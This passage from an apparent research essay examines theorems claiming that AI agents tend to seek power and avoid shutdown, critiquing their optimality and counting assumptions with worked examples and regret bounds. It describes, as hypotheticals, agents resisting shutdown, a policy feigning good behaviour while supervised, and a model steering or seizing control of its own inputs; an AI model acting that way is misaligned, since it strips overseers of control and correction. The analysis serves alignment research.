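*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the requirement of optimality. It considers any decision procedure with a setting that can be rearranged, such as a reward function. The procedure is $n$-retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if every setting that favours A has $n$ rearrangements that favour B, and no two of those settings share any of these rearrangements. Every orbit, meaning the set of all rearrangements of a given setting, then contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour B as favour A.

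The robot is 2-retargetable from the off state to the rooms. It would still be 2-retargetable if it always chose the final state with the *lowest* reward, because the off state gets the lowest reward, 0, in only two of the six assignments. A robot that picks a final state at random avoids shutdown two thirds of the time, whatever the rewards are. A robot that always switches itself off is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

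This generality is a strength, but it also means the theorem can't by itself show that more capable agents seek more power, since a perfect maximiser and a perfect minimiser have the same tendency. Turner and Tadepalli connect capability to power with a separate example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards it gets for collecting items. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms is easier to redirect. If it stays in the first room to get a key, swapping the reward for keys with the reward for swords makes it leave to fetch a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

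The theorem supports opposite predictions depending on whether the rearranged rewards are attached to moves or to final outcomes. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. Suppose that only moving down avoids death. If rewards are attached to moves, four fifths of the rearrangements favour a fatal move. If they are attached to final outcomes, most rearrangements favour survival, because the player can reach many more outcomes by staying alive. To apply the theorem to a language model, we would need to know that changing the model's training reward steers it towards different long-term outcomes, and not merely different ways of wording an answer.

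### Goals that fit the training data

Designers train with one particular reward function, so counting all the functions they might have chosen is of limited use. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore counted the goals an agent might have learned from a fixed reward. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. Rearranging the rewards of states that never occurred in training always produces another member of the set.

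The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to states that it can revisit. Shutdown pays its reward once, whereas a revisitable state can pay many times. If the agent takes $k$ steps to reach such a state and then stays there, the state's reward counts

$$\frac{\gamma^{k-1}}{1-\gamma}$$

times as much as an equal reward for shutdown. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this exceeds 1 for states up to 22 steps away, and at 0.99 for states up to 459 steps away.

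If shutdown is optimal under some goal, swapping its reward with that of any of these states makes shutdown suboptimal. With $n$ such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals (ignoring ties), which is at least 90% for nine states.

The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal equivalent to a reward function and acts optimally for it, both in training and in the new situation. The agent must be unable to reach any training state from the new situation. Rewards must not be negative, because an agent that expected a negative reward at every step would do better to shut down. To turn the share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set.

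The random choice is the weakest assumption. Turner (2024) argues against counting arguments of this general kind in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, quoting an example in which networks learned to add four-digit numbers after training on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Practically none of the functions that fit those 992 examples get even half of the other sums right, yet the trained networks generalised. So we can't infer that training will probably produce a property just because most functions that fit the data have it.

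Hubinger, a safety researcher who has defended counting arguments about deceptive AI, replied that the valid versions count parameter settings, not functions. Turner answered that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do that count.

Turner's objection seems right about the probability, though it doesn't refute the theorem. Goals that avoid shutdown could make up 90% of the compatible set even if 99% of training runs produced a general habit of accepting shutdown. But the objection is no reason to expect that habit, and we would need evidence about how networks generalise to know whether training produces it.

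In the same essay, Turner writes that he misspent thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems because he had assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to reason about alignment, although he thinks the retargetability paper has some chance of applying to realistic agents.

| Version | What the agent must be like | What remains unproved |
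|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Exactly optimal in a finite, visible environment | That trained agents are optimal, and that designers' rewards resemble most rewards |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Retargetable between final outcomes | That real training is retargetable in this way |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Optimal for a learned goal, in training and in a new situation | That training picks goals at random from those that fit |

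*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that advanced policies will probably learn broad, misaligned goals, and that power is useful for achieving many such goals. A policy with such a goal would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so training would reinforce the goal. Because this argument does not rely on an optimum, it avoids replacing one with another, but it depends on evidence about which goals networks learn.

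Even a proven tendency might be too weak to support the conclusions people draw from it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor a leading informal argument establishes a claim strong enough to show an existential risk. The robot that enters a corridor instead of shutting down has kept two options open, which is much weaker than taking control of anything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but adds that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others, so the tendency predicts nothing there. It would be more informative about agents with a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

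### A definition that refers to the optimum

The same substitution can occur inside a definition. In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Hubinger (2020) calls an objective function outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if pursuing its apparent goal without mistakes would not lead to actions that people would judge harmful.

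Assuming perfect training separates faults in the objective from faults in training. A reward for making as many paperclips as possible is a faulty objective, because perfect training would only produce a better paperclip maximiser. In *Is "outer alignment" meant to be applicable in the general case?*, Hubinger assigns the objective and the environment to outer alignment, and the architecture, the optimiser and the solutions they tend to produce to inner alignment. This division is useful for diagnosing failures if everyone means the same optimum.

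Arguments about scaling often do not replace one optimum with another. Hubinger explains in a footnote that an optimal model must have optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters, and he confirms in the comments that this includes deployment. In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth instead defines the optimal policy by its expected reward on the training distribution. These definitions lead to different diagnoses of CoinRun. Running to the right was optimal in every training level, so by Wentworth's definition the fault lies in the training objective and its data, whereas by Hubinger's definition a policy that runs past the coin in deployment is not optimal, and the fault lies in how the agent generalised.

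Read literally, the footnote also describes a training optimum over a larger data set. A forecaster with the lowest possible loss on every day it encounters would have to forecast a 100% chance of rain on each day that turned out wet. Its loss would be zero, lower than that of the population optimum. A commenter on *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* objects that memorising the answers to a finite set of inputs always achieves a perfect loss, so if a model that did this could never be intent aligned, no objective could be outer aligned. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* notes that defining optimal performance requires a distribution as well as a loss function, and that the distribution is often hard to specify.

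The objective can be ambiguous too. Suppose that a language model's answers affect what people ask it next. One wrong prediction adds 0.1 nats to the loss now but leads people to send ten easy texts, each of which lowers the loss by 0.05 nats. A model with the lowest total loss over its history would make the wrong prediction, because that lowers the total by 0.4 nats. In the extreme case, it would take control of its own inputs. A model that gives the best prediction on every input it receives would do neither.

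In the discussion under *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, the post's author argues that supervised training favours the second model, because each update penalises the wrong prediction and gives no credit for the easier texts that follow. A critic agrees that this probably holds for plain stochastic gradient descent, but says tuning the training settings in an outer loop can have the opposite effect.

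A good result at the idealised optimum therefore doesn't guarantee a good result in a trained network, and a bad one can also mislead. One commenter points out that the literal optimum for "do the best possible science" would take over the world to get more computers and laboratories. A weak model trained on that objective couldn't carry out such a plan and might never come close to forming one.

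### How a property can vanish near the optimum

Let every episode have a return between 0 and 1, and let $B$ be a set of situations that the optimal policy enters in at most a share ε of episodes. Now take a policy that acts optimally everywhere else but arbitrarily in $B$. The two policies behave identically until they enter $B$, so

$$\text{regret}=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{enter }B)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

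where $J$ is the expected return. A property that the exact optimum has in $B$ can therefore be completely absent at a regret of ε.

Suppose people try to shut an agent down in one episode out of 10,000. A policy that always accepts shutdown and one that always resists it differ in average return by at most 0.0001. A nearly optimal policy may therefore always accept shutdown when the exact optimum always resists, or always resist when the optimum accepts. So a proof that the optimum is safe or unsafe doesn't show how a nearly optimal policy will behave in these rare episodes.

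Small differences in reward have a similar effect even in common situations. If the reward is 0.50 for being off and 0.51 for being in the better room, the robot can shut down every time and lose only 0.01 in reward.

Limits on what an agent can learn can reverse a tendency that optimal policies have. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third state, one leads to a fourth, and an astronomically large number of others lead to a fifth. A perfect optimiser has more power on the right because it can choose among three final states there instead of two. But an agent that learns by trying random actions will almost certainly discover only one of those three, so it has more power on the left. If the final states have independent random rewards,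 the optimal policy goes right for three fifths of reward functions, whereas the learner goes left for two thirds of them.

### When approximate optimality is enough

Trained networks are never exactly optimal, but dismissing every theorem about capable agents for that reason would be equally wrong. The world-model theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Nayebi, for example, allow some regret. Anyone who objects to applying these theorems has to show that a network exceeds the permitted regret, or that nobody has measured its regret on the relevant tasks.

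Some power-seeking results also weaken gradually. Suppose again that the robot's three final states have independent random rewards between 0 and 1. A deterministic robot whose regret is at most ε for every reward function may shut down only if being off is worth at least the better room's reward minus ε. The share of reward functions for which this holds is

$$\int_0^1 \min(1,x+\varepsilon)^2\,dx=\frac13+\varepsilon-\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}$$

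At ε = 0.1, this is about 43%. The robot therefore avoids shutdown for at least 57% of reward functions, compared with 67% at the exact optimum. The tendency remains because the limit on regret applies to every reward function separately. If the limit applied only to an average over episodes in which shutdown was very rare, this guarantee would not hold.

In small problems, the difference between learning and optimality can also be negligible. Turner and Tadepalli analyse a learner that tries the five possible first moves in Montezuma's Revenge at random, observes a fixed reward for each, and then keeps the best one it has tried. After 50 trials, the chance that it has tried all five is more than 99.99%, so it almost always finds the best move. They prove that this learner is 4-retargetable, like the perfect maximiser. A language model is in a very different position because it can't try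 every possible answer.

A sound version of the scaling argument would use regret instead of log loss in its central step. Researchers would measure regret on the tasks named in a theorem, for models of several sizes. If a model's regret fell below the theorem's limit, the theorem would apply to that model even if its log loss were still far from the floor. Predictions about larger models would then depend on whether the trend in regret continued, which researchers could check on each new model.

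### Does gradient descent select among networks?

Scaling arguments often assume that training selects the best network. Wentworth's definition of a selection theorem treats training as a selection process, but some researchers doubt that training is one. Natural selection needs a population of varied candidates, some of which leave more descendants than others, whereas gradient descent changes a single network that nothing competes with or replaces.

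Those who defend the comparison reply that both processes improve a design through small local changes, with little or no foresight. They suggest thinking of gradient descent as choosing among all possible small steps. For a short step of length η, the change in loss is approximately $\nabla L(\theta)\cdot\Delta$, so the best choice is

$$\Delta=-\eta\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}$$

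which points in exactly the direction that gradient descent takes. Some mathematical models of evolution are also gradient flows, the continuous version of gradient descent. Another suggestion is that training selects among useful circuits already present in the random starting network. That would be selection in a more literal sense, but it is a contested hypothesis about how networks learn.

The analogy is sound for small steps, but choosing among them never involves comparing the current network with a very different one that might be much better. Gradient updates can also be much slower than natural selection. In the earlier example of a better method that is almost never tried, exact gradient steps took about 10 million updates to raise its probability from one in a million to one half, because the policy's small probability of using the method multiplies the size of each update. In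 a simple model of natural selection, a variant's advantage has its full effect however rare the variant is. If selection raised the odds of the better method by 5% in each generation, roughly the corresponding rate, the same change would take about 280 generations.

Calling training "selection" is harmless if it means only that training tends to lower the loss. That tendency does not imply that the finished network has the lowest loss of all possible networks, or that the network itself aims at low loss. Anyone whose argument relies on either claim has to explain which other networks the algorithm could have reached from its starting point, and why it would have reached the best of them before training stopped.
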